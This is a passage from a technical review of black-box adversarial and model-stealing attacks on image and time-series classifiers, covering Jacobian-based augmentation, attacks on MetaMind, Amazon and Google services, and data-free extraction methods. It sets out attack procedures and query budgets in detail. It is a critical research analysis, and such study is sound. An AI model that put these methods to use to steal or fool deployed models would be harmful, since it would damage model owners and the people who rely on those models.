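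The nearest-neighbour classifier has no gradients, so even the "white-box" attacker needed a student to attack it. Unlike the black-box attacker's student, this one also learned from true labels and from confidence scores derived from the distances. Across the 42 datasets, the extra information made no statistically significant difference to the number of successes (p = 0.19). This fits the theoretical point that labels are the easiest part of a test set to replace.

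### How much data the attacker received

Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, extended the attack to series that record several measurements at once, such as a hand's movement in three directions. They used 18 datasets and again split each test set in half. Their description of the datasets allows a comparison of how much data the attacker and the target each had. The last three columns of this table count successful attacks.

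| Dataset | Series the target trained on | Half the test set | Ratio | Black-box, nearest neighbour | Black-box, convolutional | White-box, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERing | 30 | 135 | 4.5 | 30 | 9 | 118 |
| Handwriting | 150 | 425 | 2.8 | 49 | 2 | 94 |
| JapaneseVowels | 270 | 185 | 0.7 | 28 | 17 | 224 |
| Libras | 180 | 90 | 0.5 | 31 | 3 | 24 |
| PenDigits | 7,494 | 1,749 | 0.2 | 293 | 129 | 850 |

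On ERing, a dataset of finger gestures, the attacker received four and a half times as much data as the target's developer had used. On Handwriting, which has 26 classes, the target learned from about six examples of each letter, while the attacker had about 16. These two datasets are unusual. Across the collection, the attacker typically receives about half as much data as the developer used, which is still a lot for someone who is supposed to be an outsider.

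The counts are hard to convert into success rates. According to the method description, they come from the attacker's half of the test set, but the 224 successes for JapaneseVowels exceed the 185 series in that half. Comparing the columns is safer if all three attacks used the same series. Over all 18 datasets, the black-box attack on the convolutional network succeeded 245 times and the white-box attack 3,018 times. On ERing, the black-box attacker had far more data than the developer but succeeded only 9 times, compared with 118 for the white-box attacker, who had the target's gradients.

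This is a reason not to assume that giving the attacker test data always inflates the reported threat. An attack can be stronger with test data than it would be in practice and still be weak. Neither study measured the inflation, which would have required repeating the attack with fewer series or with series from another source.

### The argument that this attacker is realistic

Karim and colleagues considered realism when defining their attacker, which sees neither the target's internals nor its training set, receives only hard labels and has no true labels. They consider the last restriction important because labelling a time series can take expertise. Few people can tell one heart condition from another in a recording, whereas almost anyone can sort photographs of cats and dogs. Harford and colleagues repeat the argument for multivariate series.

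The argument justifies withholding labels but does not explain how the attacker got the recordings. Karim and colleagues observe that time-series datasets are much harder to obtain or create than image datasets, which makes an outsider less likely to have hundreds of suitable series. They justify using the test set by noting that the target never trained on it. This prevents the attacker from exploiting series the target has memorised, but the attacker still has a sample from the same patients, instruments and recording conditions.

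An attacker could often get similar data. The owner of a fitness tracker can record their own movements for weeks without any expertise. Those recordings would come from one body and perhaps from a different sensor, so they would belong with the plentiful, partly similar data that Suya and colleagues found nobody using. Karim and colleagues describe the attack by Papernot and colleagues, which uses synthetic data instead, but they did not test it on time series.

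### Time-series attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on time series still uses "black-box" without specifying what data the attacker has. *ReLATE+* (2025), a system for detecting attacks and choosing models that resist them, defines a black-box attacker as one who knows nothing of the model's internals and relies only on its outputs. Its example is the Boundary Attack, which requires many queries but no dataset. The attack starts from an input that the target already misclassifies and gradually makes it more like the original input, checking after each step that the target still misclassifies it.

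*GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker much more access. Its main method trains a generator by passing altered series through the target and backpropagating through its layers, which the paper acknowledges requires white-box access. The paper also states that the attacker has no access to the target or its weights and so cannot compute its gradients, but this is true only after training, when the generator is in use.

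Their second method uses the gradients once, to compute an adversarial example for every series in the original training set. It stores the changes made to each series and trains a generator to imitate them. They suggest that a black-box attack could supply these changes instead, but the attacker would still need series to alter, and in the experiments these came from the target's own training data. Baronov and colleagues also recommend training a substitute model on the same training set as the target and, ideally, using the same architecture. This helps maximise transfer, but an outsider could rarely do it.

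With the main method, the best generators changed the target's answer on 18.5% to 97.3% of test series, depending on the dataset and the target. These rates count every changed answer, even those that were already wrong, a measure that Karim and colleagues had rejected. The attacker had inside access during training, so the rates can't be compared directly with the results of the 2019 attack, even though both studies used the UCR archive.

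Forecasting models predict the next values in a series instead of assigning it to a class, and attacks on them often rely on queries. *TSFAdv* targets forecasting models that users reach through an online service. It estimates the gradient from the model's outputs on many slightly altered inputs, and it saves queries by concentrating on the frequencies to which the forecast is most sensitive. Xiao, Yang and colleagues object that earlier black-box attacks on forecasting need continuous access to the target, and need more computation as the model and data become more complex.

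## A synthetic dataset grown from a few examples

The attacker in the time-series studies held half of a benchmark's test set. An older attack on image classifiers started from about a hundred images, and in one experiment the researchers drew those images themselves. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) first described this older attack in *On the Integrity of Deep Learning Oracles*, and the final version of the paper appeared in April 2017 as *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*.

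Earlier attacks relied on either detailed knowledge of the target or a separately collected training set. Papernot and colleagues present their attack as the first practical demonstration that an attacker could control a remotely hosted neural network without either. Their attacker sees only hard labels and has no large dataset.

### How the dataset grows

The attack builds its training data in a loop:

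1. The attacker collects a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. The attacker chooses an architecture for the substitute. General knowledge of the task is enough for this, since convolutional networks are known to suit images.
3. The attacker sends each new input to the target and records the hard label.
4. The attacker trains the substitute from scratch on all the labelled inputs so far.
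5. The attacker uses the substitute to make one new input from every existing one, adds these to the dataset and returns to step 3.

Papernot and colleagues call step 5 Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. If S(ρ) is the set of inputs after ρ rounds, the next set is

S(ρ+1) = {x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[label]) : x ∈ S(ρ)} ∪ S(ρ)

The part in braces describes the new inputs, and ∪ S(ρ) means that the attacker keeps all the old ones. J_F(x) is the Jacobian of the substitute F at the input x, a table of slopes with one row for each class and one column for each pixel (10 rows and 784 columns for MNIST). The entry for "7" and a given pixel is how fast the substitute's confidence in "7" changes as that pixel's value increases. The attacker takes only the row for the label that the target gave to x, keeps the sign of each slope, and moves each pixel by λ in the direction of its sign. Papernot and colleagues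 used λ = 0.1.

Suppose an image had only three pixels, with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the target labelled it "7". If the substitute's slopes for "7" are −0.3, 1.2 and 0.05, their signs are −1, +1 and +1. Moving each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its sign gives a new input of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.6. The attacker sends this input to the target and adds it to the dataset with the label the target returns.

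This step resembles the fast gradient sign method but goes in the opposite direction. That method lowers a model's confidence in the correct label, while a positive λ raises the substitute's confidence in the label that the target gave. The substitute's confidence that the new image is a 7 should therefore be even higher. If the target labels it a 1, the substitute has made an error that the next round of training can correct. Papernot and colleagues reason that the output varies most along these directions, so the substitute needs more labelled inputs there. They designed their method to reproduce the target's decision boundaries with few queries, not to read digits accurately.

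Starting from real digits also avoids the problem with random noise, which had produced substitutes that learned nothing. After six rounds each seed has 64 versions, including the original. Each version is the result of zero to six steps, three on average, so no pixel has moved by more than 0.6 and most have moved much less. The synthetic inputs therefore stay close to real handwriting. But all 64 versions of a 7 come from one person's handwriting, so the attacker learns little about styles that are missing from the seeds.

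### Counting the queries

The dataset doubles in every round, so n seeds become n × 2^ρ inputs after ρ rounds. A hundred seeds become 6,400 inputs after six rounds. The attacker needs to query each input only once, so the total is also 6,400 queries, half of them in the last round. After ten rounds the total is 102,400, more than the 70,000 images in MNIST.

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues slowed this growth with reservoir sampling, which draws a fixed number of items from a list, giving each an equal chance of selection. The first three rounds still double the dataset. In each later round, the attacker picks 400 existing inputs at random and makes new inputs only from those. Ten rounds then take 100 × 2³ + 400 × 7 = 3,600 queries.

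| Rounds | Queries with doubling | Queries with reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 800 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 3,600 |

They also used a "periodic step size", switching λ between 0.1 and −0.1 every three rounds. A negative λ moves inputs towards the substitute's decision boundary instead of deeper into a class, which may be why the change helped. Against a neural network trained on MNIST, the original method produced a substitute that agreed with the target on 78.01% of test images. The periodic step raised this to 89.28%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 82.90%, still better than the original method, but used only a small fraction of the queries.

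These query counts are tiny compared with the billions that exact extraction from hard labels can take. Papernot and colleagues point out that even the early attack by Tramèr and colleagues used 108,200 queries to recover a network with 2,225 parameters. Their own substitutes had over 100,000 parameters and took 2,000 queries to train, but were not guaranteed to match the target.

### The attack on MetaMind

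The main experiment targeted MetaMind, a start-up whose online service trained neural networks on data that customers uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images and waited about 36 hours. The service gave them a classifier, and MetaMind measured its accuracy at 94.97% on images it had set aside. They could not see the classifier's architecture, parameters or training method, and it answered each query with only a label.

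They then attacked this classifier from two different seed sets. The first had 150 images from the MNIST test set, 100 for training and 50 for validation. For the second, they drew ten examples of each digit on a laptop trackpad and converted the drawings to MNIST's format. They used the drawn digits to rule out the possibility that the attack worked only because MNIST's test images resemble its training images.

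The table shows each substitute's accuracy on the test images that had not served as seeds.

| Rounds of augmentation | Drawn seeds | Test-set seeds | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.70% | 24.86% | 6.2 |
| 1 | 19.89% | 41.37% | 21.5 |
| 2 | 29.79% | 65.38% | 35.6 |
| 3 | 36.87% | 74.86% | 38.0 |
| 4 | 40.64% | 80.36% | 39.7 |
| 5 | 56.95% | 79.18% | 22.2 |
| 6 | 67.00% | 81.20% | 14.2 |

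Both substitutes classified digits poorly by the standards of the time, but Papernot and colleagues used each one to alter all 10,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. They then sent the altered images to MetaMind, whose classifier got 84.24% wrong when the images were made using the substitute with test-set seeds, and 78.72% wrong when they were made using the one with drawn seeds.

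### What the test-set seeds were worth

These two results are a small, direct test of one kind of test-set access, because the two attackers differed mainly in where their seeds came from. Replacing test images with drawings lowered the substitute's accuracy by 14.2 percentage points but attack success by only 5.5 points. Losing the test images would therefore have hurt an attacker who wanted to steal a digit reader much more than one who wanted to fool it. The drawn digits also did worse at the other perturbation sizes that Papernot and colleagues tried, except at ε = 0.2.

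With 10,000 altered images in each group, a gap of 5.5 points is too large to be explained by which images were altered. Chance in training could still account for some of it, since the comparison uses only one substitute of each kind. More queries might also have narrowed the gap. The substitute with drawn seeds gained ten points in the sixth round alone and may still have been improving, while the one with test-set seeds had gained less than one point since the fourth round. A seventh round would have required another 6,400 queries.

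The result does not hold for every task, since few other inputs are as easy to imitate as handwritten digits. The experiment also compares a hundred test images with a hundred drawings, so it measures the value of test images as seeds but does not show how much an attacker would gain from all 10,000.

### Traffic signs

Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on a harder task, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has colour images of 43 types of sign. They trained the target on their own machine with 35,000 images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The attacker's seeds were the first 500 or 1,000 images of the benchmark's test set. They used larger seed sets than for MNIST because each colour image has 3,072 input values, compared with 784 for an MNIST image.

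Six rounds of doubling turn 1,000 seeds into 64,000 inputs, so this attacker collected more labels than the target's developer had training images. The two substitutes built from 1,000 seeds reached 71.42% accuracy, and the one built from 500 seeds reached 60.12%. At ε = 0.3, between 64.24% and 69.03% of the adversarial examples fooled the target. Examples from the 500-seed substitute fooled it at least as often as those from the other two.

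The experiment didn't test seeds from outside the benchmark. A realistic attacker could photograph road signs, but the photographs would differ from the benchmark's in camera, weather and framing, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would matter.

### Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues' last targets were MNIST classifiers trained by Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services, which also trained models automatically on uploaded data. The classifiers were 92.17% and 92% accurate, respectively. Amazon's service returned confidence scores too, but the researchers used only the labels. The seeds were 100 MNIST test images, and the substitutes were a neural network and a logistic regression model. The table gives the share of test images altered at ε = 0.3 that each service misclassified.

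| Queries | Amazon, neural network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, neural network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with periodic step and reservoir sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The figures usually quoted from this work are 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google, both after 800 queries. Papernot and colleagues learned from Amazon's documentation that its model was itself a logistic regression, which explains the Amazon result. They could not find out what kind of model Google used.

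Logistic regression is so easy to attack that the queries may have added little. In the transfer experiments with separate sets of 10,000 MNIST images, adversarial examples made on one logistic regression model fooled the others more than 94% of the time at the same ε, without any queries. An attacker with MNIST's 10,000 test images and their true labels could have trained such a model offline and expected a similar result. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different targets, but it suggests that 100 seeds and 800 queries can match a full labelled test set when the target is this simple.

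### Substitute accuracy and attack success

The evidence that more accurate substitutes make much better adversarial examples is mixed. The results for the drawn digits and the traffic signs both suggest that the link is weak, since large differences in accuracy came with little or no difference in success. If the link were strong, an attacker with more realistic data would have a large advantage.

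Papernot and colleagues also trained nine substitutes with different architectures against a single MNIST target of their own, which had 99.50% accuracy. They saw no apparent correlation between a substitute's accuracy and the share of its adversarial examples that fooled the target at ε = 0.4:

| Substitute | Accuracy | Examples that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as the target | 82.81% | 75.74% |
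| Five other convolutional networks | 74.67% to 79.19% | 61.17% to 65.95% |
| Three networks without convolutional layers | 68.99% to 71.25% | 43.48% to 54.45% |

Across all nine substitutes, accuracy and success rise together, with a correlation of about 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. But four substitutes produce this pattern. The one that shared the target's architecture was best on both measures, and the three without convolutional layers were worst on both. Among the other five there is no positive relation, and the substitute with the second-lowest accuracy of the five had the highest success. Having a similar architecture seems to help with both accuracy and transfer, and small gains in accuracy beyond that seem to do little for the attack.

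The table suggests that the choice of architecture matters more than Papernot and colleagues concluded when they called its impact limited. The attacker gained about ten points by guessing the exact architecture instead of using a different convolutional network, and lost at least another seven by leaving out convolution. Both effects are larger than the 5.5-point difference between drawn digits and test images, although the two experiments used different targets and different values of ε.

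### Other kinds of target

The substitute needs slopes because the attacker uses them to generate new inputs, but the target doesn't need them. Papernot and colleagues tested this by imitating five kinds of MNIST classifier, starting each time from the first 100 test images. The targets included a decision tree, which classifies images by a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels, and a support vector machine, which places its boundaries as far as possible from the training examples. The table gives the agreement between substitute and target on the test set after nine rounds with the periodic step.

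| Target | Neural network substitute | Logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.28% | 69.20% |
| Logistic regression | 89.16% | 84.01% |
| Nearest neighbour | 85.67% | 71.02% |
| Support vector machine | 83.79% | 82.19% |
| Decision tree | 61.10% | 34.14% |

Decision trees were the hardest to imitate, possibly because their outputs jump at fixed thresholds instead of changing smoothly. Support vector machines failed as substitutes. One matched 79.80% of another support vector machine's labels, but only about 12% of the labels from a neural network or a logistic regression model, which is close to guessing among ten digits.

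### Defences

The attack got past two leading defences of its time. One was defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened confidence scores of an earlier network and so flattens the new network's slopes around the training images. The fast gradient sign method fails against such a network even when the attacker has its weights, because there is almost no slope to follow. The substitute in the black-box attack learns only from labels and has ordinary slopes, so adversarial examples made with it still fooled the distilled network. Papernot and colleagues call this type of defence "gradient masking" because it hides the directions in which the model is sensitive without making it less sensitive.

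The other defence was adversarial training, in which the developer adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Papernot and colleagues first tried a crude version on Google's service by uploading a batch of adversarial examples with the normal training images. The new classifier was 91.25% accurate on ordinary test images. They then trained a new substitute against it for six rounds, and the classifier got every adversarial example made with that substitute wrong.

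The proper version of the defence requires generating fresh adversarial examples during training. Google's service didn't allow this, so they tested that version on a target of their own. The result depended on the size of the changes used in training. The last two columns give the share of adversarial examples that fooled the target.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Computed on the target itself | Computed on the substitute |
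|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Adversarial training with small perturbations was another case of gradient masking, in which the substitute revealed the target's weaknesses better than the target's own gradients did. After training with ε = 0.3, only 1.31% of adversarial examples succeeded at the same ε. Better data would probably not have made the attack effective, because even an attacker who had the target's weights, and so needed no data for a substitute, succeeded only 0.91% of the time with this one-step method.

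### How realistic the attacker was

Papernot and colleagues gave their attacker far less than most papers do, but their experiments favored the attacker more than their threat model did. Apart from the drawn digits, every seed came from a benchmark's test set. They argue that an attacker could easily collect so few images, which is plausible for digits and road signs. However, images collected elsewhere would not come from the target's own distribution. They showed that drawings worked against MetaMind, but went back to test images for Amazon and Google.

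The altered images were also test images. This did not help the attacker, but it means the success rates were measured on clean, centred, MNIST-style digits. A forger's photograph of a cheque might be easier or harder to alter so that the model misreads it.

The targets ran on real commercial services but were not real products. Papernot and colleagues had created the classifiers in their own accounts and trained them on MNIST, then told the three companies what they had done. The researchers did not know what models the services had built, but they did know the training data. A bank's cheque reader would be trained on private images, and an attacker might not know how the bank crops or rescales them.

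Those classifiers were also weak by MNIST's standards. The best-trained target in the study, with 99.50% accuracy, misclassified 75.74% of the adversarial examples at ε = 0.4, even when the substitute had the same architecture. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% at a smaller ε of 0.3. The substitutes were not trained in exactly the same way, so this is only weak evidence that a carefully built product would have resisted the attack better.

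Some of the errors would have occurred without any attack, but accounting for them changes the results only slightly. MetaMind's classifier was already wrong on about 5% of ordinary images, and Amazon's and Google's on about 8%. Even if all of those images stayed wrong after the alteration, the attack must have turned at least 83% of MetaMind's correct answers into errors, 96% of Amazon's and 88% of Google's.

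The size of the changes matters more. At ε = 0.3, every pixel changes by up to 30% of the range from black to white. Papernot and colleagues judged that people could still read the digits. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, notes that researchers allow larger changes on MNIST than on other datasets, perhaps because digits stay recognisable. A bank clerk would read the right amount on such a cheque but might well wonder about the grey speckle.

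The attacker also had little control over which wrong label an image received. As ε grew, MetaMind's classifier labelled most of the altered images as 4s or 8s, whatever digit they showed. At ε = 0.25, it labelled 89% of the 3s as 8s. This is enough for an attacker who only wants to cause errors, but a forger who needs a 1 to be classified as a 9 would need more control.

Finally, a service might notice thousands of slightly altered copies of the same hundred images, since they do not look like normal traffic. Papernot and colleagues suggest that several cooperating users could split the queries among themselves.

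### Whether the method works on harder tasks

Later researchers reran the attack as a baseline for their own methods, mostly with worse results. *ZOO* (2017) introduces an attack that estimates the target's slopes directly from its confidence scores. Its comparison gave the substitute attack 150 test-set images, five rounds of augmentation and the same architecture as the target, then altered images at ε = 0.4:

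| Dataset | Any wrong answer | A chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40.6% | 7.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.1% | 11.48% |

The MNIST figure is about half of what Papernot and colleagues reported for MetaMind, despite a larger ε and a matching architecture. The higher figure for CIFAR-10 needs some caution because the changes to the images were very large. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move by 0.4, the total change is about 22, measured as the square root of the sum of squares. By the same measure, the changes that *ZOO* found for this dataset averaged 0.2, and they succeeded every time.

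*ZOO* needed many queries to reach this precision. Each step measures 128 slopes with two queries each, and the MNIST attack allowed 3,000 steps, or 768,000 queries for one run on one image. The substitute attack needed at most 4,800 queries in total and could then alter any number of images. *ZOO* describes the substitute attack as hardly scalable to large networks trained on ImageNet, because training a big enough substitute and generating enough data for it would take too many resources, but its ImageNet comparison includes no result for the substitute attack.

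The evidence against the method is stronger for model theft. *MAZE* (2020), which trains a generator to invent inputs without any real examples, compares its results with those of Jacobian-based augmentation on four datasets, including SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. The augmentation attack started with 100 examples from the target's distribution, ran for six rounds and had access to full confidence scores.

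| Dataset | Target's accuracy | Substitute, augmentation from 100 seeds | Substitute, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.04% | 62.65% | 37.59% |
| SVHN | 95.25% | 17.16% | 77.68% |
| German traffic signs | 97.43% | 12.80% | 18.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 25.11% | 10.00% |

On house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs, the substitute would have learned more from random noise than from the synthetic dataset. *MAZE* attributes this partly to the synthetic inputs staying too close to the hundred seed images, even over thousands of queries. Accuracy stopped improving after the sixth round. The SVHN result also qualifies the earlier finding that a substitute learns nothing from noise. The attacker in *MAZE* received confidence scores, which give much more information about a meaningless image than a hard label does.

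*MAZE*'s own attack used 30 million queries, more than 4,600 times the 6,400 used for augmentation, so its higher accuracies, between 82.9% and 94.32%, do not show that it makes better use of each query. The comparison also measures only accuracy. A substitute with 25% accuracy is useless for copying the model, but it might still produce some adversarial examples that transfer.

The traffic-sign results show how much the number of seeds can matter. Papernot and colleagues reached 71.42% accuracy from 1,000 seeds and 60.12% from 500, while the rerun in *MAZE* reached 12.80% from 100. The targets and substitutes had different architectures, which may account for some of the gap. But with 43 types of sign, 100 seeds provide just over two examples of each on average, compared with about 23 from 1,000 seeds, and a random sample that small could easily miss some types. On MNIST, 100 seeds provide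 ten examples per class, and anyone can write the digits by hand. The advantage of holding a test set therefore grows with the number of classes and the difficulty of finding examples.

*HODA* (2021), a method for detecting model theft, supports the same conclusion with a fairer comparison, giving every attack 50,000 queries against classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Attackers who sent real photographs from a different public dataset built significantly better substitutes than those who used Jacobian-based augmentation or an improved version of it. *HODA* left augmentation out of its tests on larger images, citing earlier work that found it performed very poorly on them.

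Despite these results, the attack became a standard baseline, and its choice of seeds became a convention. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) ran it against several defences, using the first 150 test images of MNIST and the first 150 of CIFAR-10 as seeds. These reruns did not use the drawn digits. *DeepTracer* (2025), which embeds watermarks in models so that owners can recognise stolen copies, still includes the attack among its tests. It describes the use of hard labels as an extension of the method, although the original attacker had only hard labels.

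## Synthetic datasets with no real examples

Jacobian-based augmentation needs seed images, which may be hard to find for a task with many or unusual classes. In data-free extraction, the attacker has no seeds and trains the substitute only on generated inputs and the target's outputs. A second network, the generator, makes these inputs by turning lists of random numbers into images. Its first images look like static, so the attacker has to train it during the attack, without real images as examples.

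### How the generator and substitute train together

The attacker repeats four steps until the query budget runs out:

1. The attacker feeds a list of random numbers, z, into the generator G, which turns it into an image, G(z).
2. The attacker sends the image to the target V and records the answer.
3. The attacker adjusts the substitute S so that its answer moves closer to the target's.
4. The attacker adjusts the generator so that its next images cause more disagreement between the substitute and the target.

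Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, write this as a game between two players with opposite goals:

min_S max_G E_z [ L(V(G(z)), S(G(z))) ]

L measures how much the two models disagree about an image, and E_z is the average over the random lists. Training the substitute lowers this average. Training the generator raises it, because the substitute has nothing to correct on images where the two models already agree.

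Data-free extraction borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. A GAN's generator usually imitates a fixed collection of images, but in data-free extraction the generator's target changes whenever the substitute improves, because different images then expose the substitute's errors.

Truong and colleagues found that if L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two models' probabilities, its slopes become very small as the substitute approaches the target, which makes the generator hard to train. They instead add up the absolute differences between the models' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Suppose the target gives two classes probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. If the substitute improves from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.89 and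 0.11, the divergence falls from 0.23 to 0.0005, a factor of about 430, while the difference in logits falls from 1.79 to 0.11, a factor of only 17.

### Getting round the missing gradient

Step 4 requires the attacker to know how changing each pixel would affect the disagreement between the substitute and the target. The attacker can calculate the effect on the substitute's output from its weights, but the effect on the target's output depends on weights the attacker doesn't have.

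The first methods estimated this effect with extra queries. In 2020, Zhou, Wu and colleagues introduced DaST, which trains a generator and a substitute together to make adversarial examples. *MAZE* and DFME, the method of Truong and colleagues, followed later that year and aimed to copy the target. Both assume that the target returns confidence scores. The attacker moves the image x a small distance ε in a random direction u, queries the target again and measures how much the disagreement L changed. With m random directions and an image of d pixel values, the estimated gradient is

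∇ₓL ≈ (d/m) · Σᵢ [(L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)) / ε] · uᵢ

Each direction takes one more query. Both methods estimate slopes only for the image, which has 3,072 values in CIFAR-10, because estimating them for the generator's millions of parameters would take far too many queries. The attacker knows the generator's weights, so they can calculate its slopes from the image's by ordinary backpropagation.

This estimate fails when the target returns only hard labels, because a tiny step almost never changes them. Later methods therefore take the gradient from the substitute, which becomes a better stand-in for the target as it trains.

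Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, call their version DFMS-HL. They first train a GAN on unrelated photographs or on computer-drawn shapes, to give the generator a rough idea of what images look like. During the attack, they reward it for producing images that resemble those pictures and that cover all the classes evenly. They measure evenness with

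Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ

where αⱼ is the substitute's average confidence in class j over a batch of images. For ten classes, this sum is 0 if the substitute assigns every image to one class with full confidence, and about −2.3 if the average is equal for all ten. The attacker needs only the substitute's weights to push the sum down. Sanyal and colleagues found that without this term the generator made few images of some classes, and that adding it raised the substitute's accuracy by about six percentage points. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) builds its attack on the same idea.

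DisGUIDE, published by Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues in 2023, trains two substitutes and rewards the generator for images on which they disagree. If they label an image differently, at least one must differ from the target on that image, so the attacker can find useful images without estimating the target's gradient.

### Results with generators trained from scratch

Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) introduced a newer method, MetaDFME, in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* and reran DFME and DisGUIDE for comparison. The table combines their results with earlier ones. M stands for million.

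| Dataset | Method | Answers used | Queries | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DFME, rerun | Scores | 3M | 95.06% | 55.77% |
| MNIST | DisGUIDE, rerun | Labels | 1.2M | 95.06% | 79.96% |
| MNIST | MetaDFME | Labels | 1.2M | 95.06% | 90.26% |
| SVHN | DFME, rerun | Scores | 4M | 96.48% | 86.25% |
| SVHN | DisGUIDE, rerun | Labels | 2M | 96.48% | 95.40% |
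| SVHN | MetaDFME | Labels | 2M | 96.48% | 95.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAZE, quoted by Sanyal and colleagues | Scores | 20M | 95.50% | 45.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME, original result | Scores | 20M | 95.50% | 88.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME, rerun | Scores | 30M | 95.55% | 59.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFMS-HL, drawn shapes | Labels | 8M | 95.59% | 84.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | DisGUIDE, rerun | Labels | 10M | 95.55% | 81.82% |
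| CIFAR-10 | MetaDFME | Labels | 10M | 95.55% | 85.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | DFME, rerun | Scores | 30M | 77.28% | 24.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | DFMS-HL, drawn shapes | Labels | 10M | 78.52% | 43.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | DisGUIDE, rerun | Labels | 10M | 77.28% | 50.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | MetaDFME | Labels | 10M | 77.28% | 56.42% |

Results for the same method can vary widely between research groups. On CIFAR-10, DFME scored 88.10% in its original paper but 59.09% in the rerun, which used more queries. *MAZE* reported at least 91% of the target's accuracy on all four datasets, but Sanyal and colleagues quote a CIFAR-10 figure for it that is less than half of the target's accuracy.

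Some of this variation may come from how the experimenters scaled the pixels. The generators produce pixel values between −1 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues found that the DisGUIDE experiments had rescaled the target's own data to this range, although the DisGUIDE paper didn't mention it. An outsider would rarely know the exact range a target expects, so they omitted the rescaling for all the methods they tested.

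The SVHN results are less impressive than they look, because house numbers are easy to learn from poor data. Truong and colleagues trained a substitute to above 84% accuracy by querying the target with random inputs. With 2 million queries, MetaDFME's generator produced a substitute about 11 percentage points more accurate.

On MNIST, a few real examples can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Papernot and colleagues started with 150 test images and made 6,400 queries to a MetaMind classifier with 94.97% accuracy. Their substitute reached 81.20%. DisGUIDE reached 79.96% against a similarly accurate target without any real examples, but it made nearly 190 times as many queries. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different target and substitute architectures.

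*MAZE* compares attacks with and without real images more directly. With 100 random images from the target's training set, the attack took 2 to 24 times fewer queries than it did with none, and the substitute reached 97% to 100% of the target's accuracy. The attacker used the images to steer the generator towards realistic inputs. Images from elsewhere would probably have helped less, since these came from the target's own training data.

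### Choosing a substitute without test data

The attacker also has to decide when to stop querying. In a run of DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues saw the substitute's accuracy swing widely. It was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. They attribute the swings to the generator, since every update changes the mix of images the substitute learns from.

A researcher can plot the substitute's accuracy on the test set and keep the best version, but an attacker with no data like the target's can't. *Model-Guardian* (2025), a defence against data-free theft, defines the thief's goal as accuracy on the target's test set but assumes that the thief has no real samples like the target's data, and so has no way to measure that accuracy.

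A published accuracy can depend on the test set even when the attack never trained on it. Sanyal and colleagues report "saturating accuracies", meaning the accuracy at which the substitute stopped improving. If they judged this from test images, an attacker would have needed similar images to know when to stop. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem in their main comparison by reporting the substitute's accuracy when the query budget runs out.

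MetaDFME is designed to make the stopping point matter less. In each round, it copies the generator and trains the copy for two steps to produce images on which two substitutes disagree. It then moves the original generator only part of the way towards the copy, which favours features that stay useful from round to round. The attacker queries the target only after this update, using images made by the copy. The attack also stores up to a million past queries with their labels and retrains the substitutes on samples from them, so that the substitutes don't lose accuracy on earlier images.

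The table gives the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 during each quarter of the query budget, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Part of the budget | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 41.90% ± 3.48 | 54.39% ± 5.50 |
| Second quarter | 61.20% ± 2.01 | 76.37% ± 0.46 |
| Third quarter | 73.40% ± 0.80 | 81.52% ± 0.25 |
| Last quarter | 80.94% ± 0.73 | 82.95% ± 0.35 |

MetaDFME's clearest advantage is that it reaches a useful accuracy sooner. By the last quarter, the averages differ by only two points. The intervals are also a weak measure of stability, because they describe the uncertainty in the average. An attacker ends up with a single substitute, whose accuracy could fall well outside the interval.

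MetaDFME also relied on a choice that would be hard to make without test data. Nguyen and colleagues trained the copied generator for one, two or five steps per round, reaching final accuracies of 81.00%, 85.24% and 83.22% on CIFAR-10, and chose two steps for their main experiments. With one step, MetaDFME would have scored slightly below DisGUIDE's 81.82%. An attacker could use the published setting, but couldn't easily tell whether it suited a different target.

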